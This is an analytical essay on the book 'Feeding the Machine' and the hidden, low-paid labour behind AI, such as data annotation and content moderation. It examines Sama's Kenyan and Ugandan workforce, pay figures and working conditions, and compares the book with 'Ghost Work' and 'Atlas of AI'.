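# Callum Cant, "Feeding the Machine" and the critique of hidden labour in AI

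## The book and the work it describes

*Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, is a book about the people whose work goes into artificial intelligence (AI). The authors argue that chatbots, self-driving cars and social media feeds depend on a large workforce that users never see, much of it in poor countries and on low pay.

Graham is Professor of Internet Geography at the Oxford Internet Institute. Muldoon and Cant were both at Essex Business School in the year the book came out. Cant had earlier written *Riding for Deliveroo* (2019), a study of food couriers that drew on Cant's own time as one. Graham started Fairwork, a research project that scores companies out of ten on how they treat their workers, and all three worked together there. By July 2024, Fairwork had scored almost 700 companies in 38 countries, according to Graham (2024) in *The Hidden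 Human Cost of AI*, an interview about the book.

Each chapter opens with one person, and Ethics Unwrapped, a blog at the University of Texas, lists them. Mercy, a content moderator in Kenya, reviews posts and videos to decide whether they break a platform's rules. She gets through 500 to 1,000 videos in a day of eight to ten hours, or roughly one every 30 to 60 seconds. Some show suicides or beheadings, and one showed the car accident that killed her grandfather. Anita, in Uganda, labels images for driverless cars. The others are Li, a machine learning engineer in London; Einar, a technician at a data centre in Iceland; Laura, an Irish voice artist whose recordings went into AI models without her consent; Alex, who works in an Amazon warehouse in Coventry; Tyler, a Silicon Valley investor; and Paul, who organises moderators and annotators in Africa.

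The portraits come from over a decade of research, during which the team carried out hundreds of interviews and spent thousands of hours in the field. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) lists the main projects. The team studied outsourcing firms in East Africa between 2010 and 2014, and remote-work platforms in eight countries from 2014 to 2020. Fairwork then surveyed 613 platform workers in 84 countries. The fieldwork specifically on AI is recent and fairly small. It consists of 46 interviews, plus observation, at three East African sites of the outsourcing company Sama in April and May 2023. So the team spent most of the decade studying digital outsourcing in general, before the boom that followed ChatGPT. That suits the book's claim that AI companies took over an existing labour market. But all four projects concern outsourced and platform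 work, so there is probably much more evidence about Anita's job than about Li's or Tyler's.

### How video becomes training data

Anita is a data annotator. A model learns to recognise cyclists from a great many pictures in which annotators have already marked the cyclists.

Schmidt (2019), in *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data*, describes how training data is made for self-driving cars. Cars film the traffic, and the developer takes still images from the video. A camera typically records 30 frames a second and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the developer can keep just one a second, as NVIDIA's *Training AI for Self-Driving Vehicles* suggests for early research. An annotator then labels each still, either by drawing a box round each object and naming it or by the slower method of semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a label (road, pavement, pedestrian) and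 can take a person up to two hours per image.

Somebody else then checks the result. *MUSES* (2024), which presents a set of 2,500 driving images, reports how long each stage took. An image of medium difficulty needed three hours of drawing and two hours and forty minutes of checking. After the checks, the client trains a model on the images, and people then have to judge the decisions that the trained model makes in traffic. The chief executives whom Schmidt interviewed thought the market for this later work was, or would become, the more important one.

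Software does part of the drawing. *GAZE* (2025) reports trials in which a program labelled long videos and people then corrected its labels, which cut the time people spent by about 30%.

Most car companies buy this labour from outsourcing centres (often called BPOs, for business process outsourcing), whose employees do work for other firms. The client signs a commercial contract with the centre, which hires the annotator under a separate employment contract. The annotator has no contract with the client. The client can press for a lower price without setting wages, and the centre, which competes with other centres for the business, has to find the saving somewhere. Confidentiality clauses keep these arrangements secret. Schmidt could not get official confirmation of which car makers used which suppliers, because the industry treats that as a trade secret.

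The alternative to a centre is a microwork platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that hands small paid tasks to self-employed people at home. Muldoon and colleagues stress that platform workers may earn a few cents a task and have no employment protection, while a centre has managers, employees and better data security, and charges more for them.

In 2018, the platform company Scale charged $6.40 to segment a whole image. Schmidt observes that if a person working without software needs up to two hours for that image, no supplier could pay a Western minimum wage and make a profit. Suppliers close the gap with better tools and lower-paid workers.

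### What 800 hours of labelling would cost

Muldoon has said that labelling one hour of driving video takes 800 hours of work. Ethics Unwrapped gives Anita's pay as slightly over a dollar an hour, so at her rate the labelling would cost a little over $800 in wages. Futurism reported that Tesla's annotators in the United States earn about $20 an hour, which would bring the cost to about $16,000.

The wage is the better supported of the two numbers. Schmidt's independent figure for experienced platform workers doing similar tasks in 2018 was one to two dollars an hour, with beginners earning much less.

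The origin of the 800-hour figure is unclear. It is a round number and looks like a trade rule of thumb, so it is worth comparing with measured labelling times. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames, so 800 hours of labelling allows about 27 seconds for each. If labellers work on only one frame a second, they have about 13 minutes for each of the 3,600 frames, which seems reasonable for drawing and checking boxes in a busy street.

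It is not nearly enough time for pixel labels. *Value of Temporal Dynamics Information in Driving Scene Segmentation* (2019) reports that professional annotators usually take about an hour and a half per image, and MUSES images took an average of 4.7 hours each, including checking. At the other extreme, *Semi-Automated Annotation of Discrete States in Large Video Datasets* (2016) describes 16 million images of drivers that people sorted by where the driver was looking, which took 6,000 hours, or 1.35 seconds per image.

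| Kind of labelling | Frames labelled per second of video | Time per frame | Labour per hour of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the driver's gaze | 30 | 1.35 seconds | about 40 hours |
| Muldoon's figure, every frame | 30 | 27 seconds | 800 hours |
| Muldoon's figure, thinned video | 1 | 13 minutes | 800 hours |
| Every pixel, usual professional time | 1 | 1.5 hours | 5,400 hours |
| Every pixel, MUSES | 1 | 4.7 hours | about 17,000 hours |

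A ratio of 800 to one is therefore believable for one common sort of job, but too high or too low by a factor of twenty for others. It also can't apply to everything a test fleet records. NVIDIA's estimate assumes 100 cars with five cameras each, driving for a working year, which gives over a million hours of video. At 800 to one, labelling all of it would occupy some 400,000 people full time. Schmidt thought the whole industry had several hundred thousand, many of them part-time. Developers must therefore be labelling a small selection or leaving much of the work to software. Some have used only software. For example, Motional's *Technically Speaking Offline Perception* announced a dataset of 1,800 hours of driving labelled this way.

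None of this weakens the book's argument much, because it depends only on the amount of work being large and the wages being low, and both are true without the 800 figure. Still, 800 is a poor figure to quote as if it were constant.

### The extraction machine

Muldoon, Graham and Cant call AI an "extraction machine" that draws in labour, creative work, data and natural resources and turns them into profit.

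The argument begins with the inputs developers need, which are labelled data, other people's writing and recordings, electricity, water for cooling and minerals for chips. Most of the people who supply these have little power to set a price. If regulation raises costs in Kenya, Graham says, the annotation jobs can move to India, and from India to the Philippines. A company may use a voice artist's recordings without paying her. A handful of companies own the data centres, undersea cables and chips needed to train a large model. "Feeding the Machine" calls this ownership "infrastructural power", and the gains go to the owners. Customers don't object, because the product looks automatic and gives them no reason to think of workers. Hardly anyone has a picture of who labelled a dataset, though most people have some picture of who sewed their shoes.

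The argument relies heavily on ownership. Ownership would explain why the money saved on labelling goes to Alphabet or Amazon rather than to the outsourcing centres or their staff, but it doesn't explain why the wage is a dollar. An oversupply of people who can do the task from anywhere is enough to explain that.

*Feeding the Machine* also argues that the practices behind AI "closely resemble previous industrial formations of control and exploitation of labour", which DeNoma identifies as the book's thesis in a review. Seaton (2026), in another review, *James Muldoon, Mark Graham, and Callum Cant*, summarises the book's evidence for this claim. Fibre-optic cables follow the ocean routes of the old telegraph cables and come ashore at ports where merchant ships once called. Former colonies supply English speakers at low cost. Managers break the work into small repetitive tasks and watch the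 people doing them, as overseers did on plantations and assembly lines.

The cable routes prove little, since a route that was good in colonial times is likely to be good now. The point about language is stronger, because it helps explain why so much of this work goes to Kenya, India and the Philippines. But the largest movement of labour that Schmidt recorded fits the colonial account badly. In 2018 around three quarters of the workforce on Spare5, a platform serving car companies, was in Venezuela, a Spanish-speaking country with a well-educated middle class that hyperinflation had just ruined. German and American firms had no old imperial tie to exploit there, but they could take advantage of the collapsed currency and good internet connections. Colonial history may well explain which countries are poor and speak English, and the work then goes wherever people will accept the lowest pay.

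### Remedies

The last chapter, "Rewiring the machine", contains five proposals. Workers should organise across borders and across levels of the industry. Consumers and civil society should put pressure on companies. Governments should regulate and make global agreements. The last two proposals, for organisations that workers run themselves and for a changed form of capitalism, are more ambitious.

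Organising across borders comes first because a national union that wins a raise may lose the jobs if the work can immediately move to another country. Graham expects isolated efforts to achieve little that lasts, and admits that data workers in Kenya or the Philippines start from "an enormous structural disadvantage". Some of the existing organising is still national. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* describes Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care and against harsh non-disclosure agreements. By Graham's reasoning, the association will need allies in the countries where its members' jobs could go.

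Graham seems more hopeful about pressure on the companies that buy annotation. They can move the work out of Kenya, but few will give up selling to Europe, so a European law that makes them answerable for their suppliers could protect workers whom Kenyan law can't. Graham's model is the anti-sweatshop campaigns, which held brands responsible for garment workers but, as Graham says, did not abolish sweatshops. Pressure on buyers is also the most practical of the proposals, because it would change purchasing contracts without changing who owns the industry. Worker-run organisations would change the ownership, but they would still have to rent computing power from the companies that the authors want to weaken.

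### Can one metaphor cover an engineer and an annotator?

The reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped admired the book's detail but suspected that many readers would find it "a bit of an overwrought attack on the excesses of capitalism". DeNoma found the thesis convincing, and Seaton's main reservation was that the proposed changes are enormous.

The complaint still has some merit. The authors write that the machine "uses human beings like raw material", but the five Spare5 workers whom Schmidt interviewed had their own views of their situation. They enjoyed the tasks and trusted the company, and the three Venezuelans' neighbours considered them relatively well off. The platform had recommended most of the five, so they were hardly typical, and the Venezuelans had come to depend on an income of $20 to $50 a week that could stop without explanation. "Extraction" describes the low pay and insecurity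 of such a job, but not the fact that it can still be the best one available.

The metaphor also has to be stretched to cover people in very different positions. In Ethics Unwrapped's reading, the machine exploits everyone in the cast except Tyler, the investor. The metaphor fits Laura best, since a company took something of hers without asking. It fits Alex less well, because the warehouse chapter is more about working under automated systems than about supplying them. Li, the engineer, does well-paid and respected work, and engineers decide what annotators have to label.

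In their research, the authors separate these groups. Muldoon and colleagues define "AI data work" as the preparation and checking of datasets and model outputs, and they explicitly exclude engineers, as well as moderators whose decisions don't feed into AI. Pay varies widely even within this narrower category. According to an account published by ADM+S, an Australian research centre, specialists with doctorates could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, though such tasks were rare, while people drawing boxes often made A$6 a day or less.

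Li and Anita both make things that a company owns and decides how to use, but so do most employees anywhere. *Feeding the Machine* acknowledges that the machine uses workers differently "depending on their positions in global capitalism", and that difference matters most to anyone who wants to change things. An engineer who dislikes the work can probably find another well-paid job, whereas Anita's employer can replace her, with someone in another country if necessary. A remedy has to address how easily she can be replaced before it can help her.

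## What the book shares with "Ghost Work" and "Atlas of AI", and what it changes

The two earlier books closest to Muldoon, Graham and Cant's also describe the workers behind AI. Gray and Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019) studies people who do small online tasks for websites and AI systems. Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) describes AI as an industry that consumes minerals, labour and data.

### Five years with online workers

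Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computational social scientist, both worked for Microsoft. They spent five years studying online workers in the United States and India. According to Matt Bodie's 2019 review for the law journal Jotwell, they drew on more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses. The workers used four platforms: Amazon Mechanical Turk, which is open to any client; UHRS, which Microsoft runs for its own staff and partners; LeadGenius, which helps sales teams; and Amara, which handles translation.

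"Ghost work" is Gray and Suri's term for the human labour behind apps, websites and AI systems. Outsiders find this labour hard to see. A worker might check whether a face matches an identity photo or decide what a slang word means.

The most important argument in "Ghost Work" concerns "automation's last mile". A program can handle most cases of a task but not all, so a company pays people to judge the rest. The company then gives its software a harder task, which produces new difficult cases that need people again. Mechanical Turk began with a failure of this kind. Crawford recounts that Amazon's software could not reliably detect duplicate product pages, so its engineers enlisted people to find them.

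If Gray and Suri are right, ghost work is a permanent kind of job, and companies can't excuse its conditions as a brief stage on the way to full automation. But their argument doesn't show how many people will be needed for it, and that number could shrink a great deal even if ghost work never disappears.

*Ghost Work* also gives a fair account of why people want these jobs. Kumuda, a mother in India, became the highest earner in her town through Mechanical Turk, and Joan, in Houston, did tasks while caring for her sick mother. Publishers Weekly's short review, *Ghost Work* (2019), notes that anonymity helps women and disabled people who would otherwise face discrimination. But workers spend unpaid hours looking for tasks and checking whether clients are honest, and they can lose their pay or their account through an automated decision they cannot appeal. Schmidt heard about a similar mix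 of benefits and harms from the Spare5 workers, and the term "ghost work" fits it more easily than "extraction" does.

Gray and Suri want platforms to let workers talk to one another and take their ratings elsewhere. They also propose a code of good practice, a safety net of public benefits or a basic income, unions or similar bodies, and a new legal definition of employment. Bodie found the definition frustratingly vague, since Gray and Suri say little about it except that it should not depend on full-time work. Most of the proposals would improve the platforms but leave their owners in place, so they are more modest than the worker-run organisations hoped for in *Feeding the Machine*, and probably easier to achieve.

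### From the lithium mine to the warehouse

In the chapter of *Atlas of AI* on the earth, Crawford drives from Silicon Valley to a lithium mine in Silver Peak, Nevada. Lithium is used in phone and laptop batteries and in backup power for data centres. Crawford argues that mining has always made money because others pay for the poisoned water and the miners' illnesses. The book extends this argument to the whole AI industry, which takes data from people's daily lives and labour from poorly paid workers, and also leaves others to pay for much of the damage.

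This is very close to the "extraction machine", and the historical argument is similar too. Crawford calls AI in the workplace a return to the industrial exploitation of the 1890s, and traces the surveillance of workers back to plantation overseers and to a factory in Russia in the 1780s. So neither the central metaphor of *Feeding the Machine* nor its comparison with earlier industry was new in 2024. The book's main advantage is its evidence. Crawford relies heavily on history and site visits, whereas Muldoon, Graham and Cant had years of interviews with workers.

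Both books describe an Amazon warehouse. Crawford toured one in New Jersey and saw many workers in knee braces and wrist guards. When she remarked on the injuries, the guide pointed out vending machines stocked with painkillers. Workers are under pressure to meet "the rate", the number of items they must pick in a given time. Abdi Muse, who runs a centre for East African workers in Minneapolis, told Crawford that Amazon fired people who missed the rate three times. After protests in Minnesota, Amazon's representatives agreed to discuss many complaints but not the rate. Executives and engineers in Seattle had set it and built it into the company's software, so local managers could not change it.

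Annotators face a similar difficulty, since the client's price limits what a manager at an outsourcing centre can pay.

Alex, the warehouse worker in *Feeding the Machine*, works in Coventry. *At the Fulfilment Centre*, in the London Review of Books, describes the system there. Software sets targets and ranks workers against each other. Those in the bottom 10 to 25 per cent get a warning even if they have met their targets, so some workers are always warned, however fast everyone works. The ranking makes no allowance for age, disability or injuries suffered at work.

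Cant and Graham also researched Amazon's British operations for *Fairwork Amazon Report 2024* (Ustek Spilda, Brittain et al., 2024), which they co-wrote. Amazon's managers arranged site visits for the report, and organisers from the GMB union supplied background. The warehouse chapter therefore probably draws on more than one man's story. But in Coventry, as in New Jersey, AI appears mainly as a means of managing workers. Crawford says openly that her chapter is about people whom employers increasingly treat like robots.

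### Who benefits when nobody sees the workers

The three books agree most closely about secrecy. Gray and Suri argue that app users give the software all the credit because they don't know that people are involved. Crawford adds two commercial motives for hiding the workers. Companies would have to pay more if they acknowledged them and treated them fairly, and investors like to believe that a product is automatic. The start-up x.ai sold a scheduling assistant called Amy as an AI agent, but contract workers were checking and rewriting Amy's messages, sometimes in fourteen-hour shifts. Crawford calls this "Potemkin AI", after the painted villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great's visitors.

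"Hidden" needs some qualification, because the people who don't see the work are mostly customers and investors in richer countries. Williams and Miceli (2023) ask whom the work is invisible to in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*. It is plainly visible in Nairobi. A reporter for 404 Media spent a few days in Kenya, and nearly everyone the reporter spoke to had labelled data or moderated content, or knew somebody who had. The road from the airport passes the business park where Sama has its offices.

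Williams and Miceli also insist that visibility is not enough, and a story in *Atlas of AI* supports them. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to expose the suffering of workers in Chicago's meat-packing plants. The rotten meat horrified readers, and Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act in 1906 but did little for the workers. Customers who learn how companies label data could just as easily demand better privacy or more accurate models rather than better conditions for the workers. This is a problem for any remedy that depends on consumers, including the one in *Feeding the Machine*.

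### The objection to "ghost work"

In their typology paper, Muldoon and colleagues criticise Gray and Suri's term "ghost work" as too broad. It covers translation, customer chat and account checks as well as preparing data for AI, and long, skilled jobs as well as very short ones. They find similar faults in other terms. "Microwork" includes filling in surveys. "Cloudwork" means any remote job that comes through an online platform, so it leaves out people who label data in an office.

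They also complain that researchers have concentrated on platforms, where workers are self-employed and scattered, and have neglected the employees of outsourcing centres. The two complaints are compatible, because "ghost work" is a broad term but Gray and Suri's evidence for it came mostly from platforms.

This criticism of Gray and Suri is a little harsh, because they set out to describe on-demand online work, whether or not it involved AI. The term also doesn't have to exclude outsourcing centres, since Williams and Miceli apply it to Sama as well as to Mechanical Turk. But a term that covers both can obscure an important legal difference. A new definition of employment might transform the position of someone on Mechanical Turk, but it would do nothing for Anita, who is already an employee, and portable ratings would not help her much either.

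Muldoon and colleagues therefore sort the organisations that arrange AI data work by asking three questions:

- Are the workers self-employed people in scattered places, or employees on the premises?
- Is the organisation an outside supplier, or part of the company that builds the AI?
- If it is an outside supplier, does it specialise in AI data or take other work too?

The answers give six types.

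| | Self-employed, scattered | Employees on the premises |
|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier, many kinds of work | Generalist platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk | Generalist outsourcing centre, such as a firm that also handles clients' finance and personnel work |
| Outside supplier, AI data only | AI data platform, such as Appen | Specialist outsourcing centre, such as CloudFactory in Nepal |
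| Part of the AI company | Internal platform, such as Microsoft's UHRS | In-house team, such as Tesla's annotators in the United States |

The paper names no company for the generalist centre or the in-house team, and the Tesla example is not the authors' own. They describe the six as ideal types, so real organisations will fit them only roughly. Sama, which they class as a specialist centre, has also moderated content for Meta.

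### Why difficult jobs go to specialists

Mechanical Turk is cheap, but the client has to divide the job into small tasks, write the instructions and check the answers. The client can refuse to pay for bad work but usually can't send it back. Few of the workers are trained to label a busy street scene.

A specialist centre takes over most of this. It trains its staff and records their skills, so it can quickly assemble a team for a large project. When annotators meet a case that the instructions don't cover, a checker can ask the client, who can then change the instructions. The client can return a faulty batch, and sensitive images stay with known employees who have signed confidentiality agreements. Centres can also help choose which images are worth labelling, which platform workers rarely do.

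Accuracy is especially important for cars. Muldoon and colleagues found that every project at Sama had to reach at least 95 per cent accuracy, and some driving clients wanted 98 or 99. In a scene with a hundred labels, that means roughly one or two mistakes instead of five. The higher standard put extra pressure on the annotators and the people who checked their work.

An in-house team would give the client even more control, but wages in the United States and Europe make it expensive. Companies often test a small sample in-house and send the rest elsewhere.

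The account of specialist centres comes largely from one firm, whose managers had an incentive to emphasise its strengths. Some AI data platforms also use specialists, making people pass a training course before they can label LiDAR, the three-dimensional laser scans that many self-driving cars use. The evidence for a shift towards specialists is therefore stronger than the evidence for a shift from platforms to offices.

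Specialisation may give some annotators a little bargaining power. Many of Sama's workers had been there for at least three to five years, and someone who can label LiDAR data is harder to replace than someone who can only draw boxes. But clients can counter this by hiring several centres at once, ranking them against each other and rewarding the best.

### Is a Facebook moderator an AI worker?

Mercy, who reviews Facebook posts in Kenya, is one of the central figures in *Feeding the Machine*. Yet the typology paper, which the same three authors wrote with Boxi Wu the same year, excludes social media moderators "whose work does not feed into AI production".

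Whether this excludes Mercy depends on what Meta does with her decisions. If Meta only deletes the videos she rejects, she is helping to run a social network. If it also uses her decisions to train an automatic filter, she is labelling data as well. Ethics Unwrapped's account of the book mentions only the first purpose, which is to remove posts that break Meta's rules and could bring the company a penalty.

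The authors don't apply the exclusion very strictly. Their examples of internal data platforms include the ones Twitter and Facebook used to find people to review posts. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) goes further and treats the African Content Moderators Union as a case of AI data workers organising. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) also treats Africa's moderation industry as part of data work.

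The wider definition is practical because outsourcing companies in Nairobi have hired people for both jobs, and the work can be almost the same. Kenyan workers who labelled violent text for OpenAI were helping to build an AI system, and what they had to read was much like what Mercy has to watch.

The wider definition does weaken the book's claim that "without us, AI ceases to function." The claim is reasonable for annotators, at least for systems that learn from labelled data. But if Facebook's moderators all stopped work, Facebook would fill up with horrible videos and Meta's language models would keep running. If the Coventry warehouse stopped, parcels would be late. Either stoppage would hurt a company that owns a lot of AI, but it wouldn't show that the AI depends on those workers.

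The claim about who profits is less affected, because Meta and Amazon gain from the low pay and heavy pressure that Mercy and Alex describe, whatever their jobs contribute to a model. An estimate of how much human labour AI requires should exclude Mercy and Alex, but someone looking for workers with a common grievance against the same companies has good reason to include them.

### The longer chain and the power to strike

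Some links between these works are explicit. Crawford cites Gray and Suri's term, and the typology paper cites both earlier books and lists *Atlas of AI* among works that don't always distinguish platforms from outsourcing centres. Comparing the books also shows similarities between the two warehouses, and between Crawford's account of extraction and the "extraction machine", but these don't prove borrowing.

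The clearest addition in "Feeding the Machine" is its account of outsourcing centres. Its coverage of the whole production chain is less original, since Crawford had already followed the chain from the lithium mine to the dumping of old electronics. Muldoon, Graham and Cant make the chain easier to picture as a set of jobs by giving chapters to an engineer, a technician, an artist and an investor, but they give none to a miner or a worker in a chip factory. Muldoon later filled some of this gap with Valdivia and Badger, tracing ChatGPT's supply chain from minerals to electronic waste and looking for points where a few companies control everything. Nvidia, for example, has an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of the market for the best AI chips. The three researchers suggest that governments and protesters could apply pressure at such points.

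"Ghost Work" and "Atlas of AI" also discuss collective action. Gray and Suri recommend unions, and found platform workers helping each other with tasks and advising beginners. Crawford describes about sixty Amazon workers, mostly women of Somali descent, who walked out of a delivery centre in Eagan, Minnesota, asking for better night pay and limits on the weight of boxes.

Muldoon and colleagues add a reason to expect more collective action at outsourcing centres. People on Mechanical Turk may never meet, but employees of a centre share a building, so they can strike and picket. Because one centre can handle most stages of a client's data work, a strike there could hold up all of those stages. This is a good argument, but Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger point out that many of the workers are on short-term contracts, and that annotation companies worry less about their reputations than a famous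 firm like Meta does. A strike is also much less effective if the client already uses a second centre in another country.

Crawford also questions whether technology is the right thing to organise around. Drivers, cleaners and warehouse staff all work under software that times them, and many don't think of themselves as tech workers. Alex may well have more to gain from allying with other warehouse workers in Britain than with annotators like Anita in Uganda, even though *Feeding the Machine* puts the two of them in the same industry.

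## Sama: Perrigo's reporting and the Fairwork study

Much of the evidence about outsourcing centres in *Feeding the Machine* concerns Sama. Leila Janah founded the company in 2008 as a non-profit to bring computer work to poor places. This is usually called impact sourcing, which means hiring disadvantaged people for outsourced work with the stated aim of reducing poverty. Sama has since become a for-profit business, but it still calls itself an "ethical AI" company and says it has helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

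### Facebook moderators in Nairobi

For *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (2022), TIME correspondent Billy Perrigo interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees and read hundreds of pages of emails, payslips and contracts. Nearly 200 people in Sama's Nairobi office were moderating Facebook for all of sub-Saharan Africa. They watched videos of murders, rapes and child abuse and decided what to remove. Managers wanted each decision made in about 50 seconds and at least 84 per cent of decisions to be right. At that pace, a moderator would review nearly 580 items in eight hours, which is in line with what Mercy described.

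Kenyan moderators took home about $1.46 an hour. Colleagues from other African countries got about $2.20, including a relocation bonus. Janah told the BBC in 2018 that Sama avoided wages that would "distort local labor markets".

At least two moderators resigned with diagnoses that included post-traumatic stress disorder, and others said they couldn't afford to get a diagnosis. A former counsellor said managers regularly refused to let moderators take breaks because breaks would reduce output. Some moderators had not known what the job involved. Daniel Motaung, a South African graduate, learned what he would be watching only after he moved to Kenya and Sama asked him to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

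In July 2019 Motaung and more than 100 colleagues threatened to strike unless Sama negotiated over their demands, which included double pay. He reasoned that Facebook could easily do without one moderator but Sama could not replace the whole office within a month. Two executives flew in from San Francisco. Employees say one executive told people in private meetings to withdraw their names or lose their jobs. The strike threat collapsed. Sama fired Motaung, accusing him of bullying colleagues into signing, which he denies. Muldoon and colleagues see two advantages in outsourcing centres, a shared building and a client in a hurry, but these were not enough here.

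Sama denied there had been a strike. It said that moderators earned three times the Kenyan minimum wage, and that a pay audit had found they were paid double the local living wage. Meta, Facebook's owner, said that it required "industry-leading pay, benefits and support" from its contractors and that it audited them.

### Toxic text for OpenAI

Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) is about a much smaller group of around three dozen people. From November 2021 OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text, some of them graphic descriptions of child abuse, murder or torture. Three teams labelled them for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that it later built into ChatGPT. Workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama put the figure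 at 70, or one every eight minutes or so.

Perrigo obtained the contracts, so the client's price can be set beside the workers' pay.

| | Dollars per hour | Share of OpenAI's fee |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fee to Sama | 12.50 | 100% |
| Labeller, after tax | 1.32 to 1.44 | about 11% |
| Senior checker who met every target, after tax | up to 2.00 | 16% |
| Sama's own range for workers' pay, after tax | 1.46 to 3.74 | 12% to 30% |

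Sama said that the fee also covered offices, benefits, checkers and team leaders, and the documents don't show how much of it was profit. Still, an extra dollar an hour would have raised a labeller's pay by about three quarters and cost 8 per cent of the fee.

All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They described counselling as rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty.

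In February 2022 Sama collected 1,400 sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and a billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI called it a miscommunication and said it had never opened the files in question. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI over the images, eight months early. Managers told some employees that the reason was instead bad publicity from the Facebook story, which TIME had published that same month.

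Most of the labellers moved to projects without the $70 monthly bonus for explicit material, and others lost their jobs. "For us, it was a way to provide for our families," one of them said. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would also stop moderating Facebook, cutting about 200 jobs. Publicity may have helped to end the harmful work, but it did not replace the lost income. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to help these workers by embarrassing their employers.

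### Fieldwork among the annotators

In *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023), Muldoon, Cant, Graham and Funda Ustek Spilda studied Sama after it had left both kinds of work. In April and May 2023 the team visited two centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, in northern Uganda, where most of the work was labelling images and video.

Sama had invited the researchers, and it arranged most of the interviews and held them in its own meeting rooms. Some workers said that managers had picked them personally. The team therefore also found current and former employees without Sama's knowledge, including moderators who had lost their jobs when the Facebook contract ended. Their number is unclear, because the article describes them as an addition to the 46 people interviewed, but Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023), in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023*, count 46 interviews in all.

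Apart from those former moderators, the researchers and Perrigo were describing different people. Exhaustion among image annotators doesn't confirm what Perrigo wrote about trauma among moderators, and the annotators' contracts may have differed from the moderators'. The methods also suit different purposes. Perrigo had leaked documents and could put specific allegations to each company, but the OpenAI story relies on four workers. The academics could watch an ordinary shift and question everyone from junior annotators to senior managers. Neither could say what share of the workforce had a given problem, because neither interviewed a random sample. Workers picked by Sama probably give too favourable a picture of the company, so their complaints deserve more weight than their praise. People who agree to talk without their employer's knowledge may well be unhappier than average.

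### A wage below Sama's own benchmark

Sama said it paid everyone a living wage, meaning enough for a worker and their family to live decently. Each year its staff calculated this wage from the local cost of food, housing, schooling and so on. For Kenya in 2022, it was 27,469 shillings a month.

One annotator showed the researchers a payslip with a base wage of 23,805 shillings, which is 3,664 shillings, or 13 per cent, below the benchmark. Another reported 28,000, a little above it, and a third said that newcomers started on 20,000. All the lowest-paid Ugandans who gave a figure earned less than Sama's benchmark for Gulu. A senior manager said that everyone reached the living wage once bonuses and benefits were included, but Sama had promised it as a minimum in its publicity.

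The standard day lasted ten hours, including one hour of breaks. Five such days make a 45-hour working week, or 195 hours in an average month. At those hours, the base wage without bonuses comes to 122 shillings an hour (about 89 US cents) and the living wage to 141 shillings ($1.03). An unpaid five-hour shift every Saturday would lower the base wage to 110 shillings an hour (80 cents).

The annotator's basic salary was $173 a month, and that of OpenAI's labellers was about $170. The $1.32 that the labellers took home looks much better than the annotator's pay, but it included bonuses.

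The benchmark also helps to test Sama's claim to Perrigo that moderators earned double the living wage. According to Sama, the living wage in Kenya rose by 14.3 per cent in 2022, so the 2021 figure must have been about 24,000 shillings. Foreign moderators took home roughly 50,000 shillings a month, about double that, but Kenyans took home only about 32,000. Sama's audit followed the dispute of 2019, when the figures may have been different. Even so, the claim seems unlikely to have been true of the Kenyans.

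### Short contracts and what managers could do with them

Managers told the researchers that most employees were on yearly contracts. But most of the workers the researchers met had contracts of one or three months, and some had contracts of a week. Between contracts, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay, sometimes for months. One person, interviewed on a Friday, had no contract for the following week.

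These contracts help to explain the unpaid overtime. Annotators who missed their daily target might have to stay an extra hour without pay, and those who were behind at the end of the week might have to come in for five or six hours on Saturday. A manager didn't need to dismiss anyone who refused, because the contract would soon run out and replacements were plentiful. Senior managers estimated that Sama had 40,000 applicants, 2,000 people who had completed its training course and 1,000 on the bench.

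Short contracts also made women more vulnerable to abuse by managers. Interviewees at more than one centre said that male managers demanded sex in return for jobs or job security, and described this as common. Others said managers benched pregnant women shortly before their due dates to avoid paying maternity leave, and one worker knew of five to seven cases. These are workers' accounts, some from follow-up interviews with a smaller group, so they don't show how often either practice occurred. Sama did not dismiss the accounts, and later began a campaign against harassment.

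### The case for Sama

There is good evidence that a job at Sama makes people better off. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a randomised trial from 2017 to 2020. Over three years, people who received training and a job at Sama earned 40 per cent more on average than those who did not. Sama advertises a 3.6-fold rise for people who join, but this before-and-after comparison is a much worse guide to the benefit than the trial, because it doesn't account for the work that many of them would have found elsewhere.

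Workers who had been at other outsourcing centres generally considered Sama one of the better employers, and a senior manager put its wages at 10 to 15 per cent above the local market rate. Some annotators had paid off debts or gone back to studying. Muldoon and colleagues accept all this, but a job can raise someone's income by 40 per cent and still pay too little to support a family. The trial also ended three years before the fieldwork, so it can't establish what conditions were like in 2023.

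Their main reply is that a centre offering longer contracts or better pay may lose clients to cheaper rivals. Sama had also raised about $85 million from investors who would want a return. The authors conclude that such pressures push any company of this kind to cut back on its social aims. Their best example is recruitment. Supervisors in Gulu said they now hired only graduates, who learn faster, although impact sourcing is supposed to help people without such advantages. In Nairobi, however, Sama reported that 70 per cent of its impact hires had lived on less than $1.90 a day.

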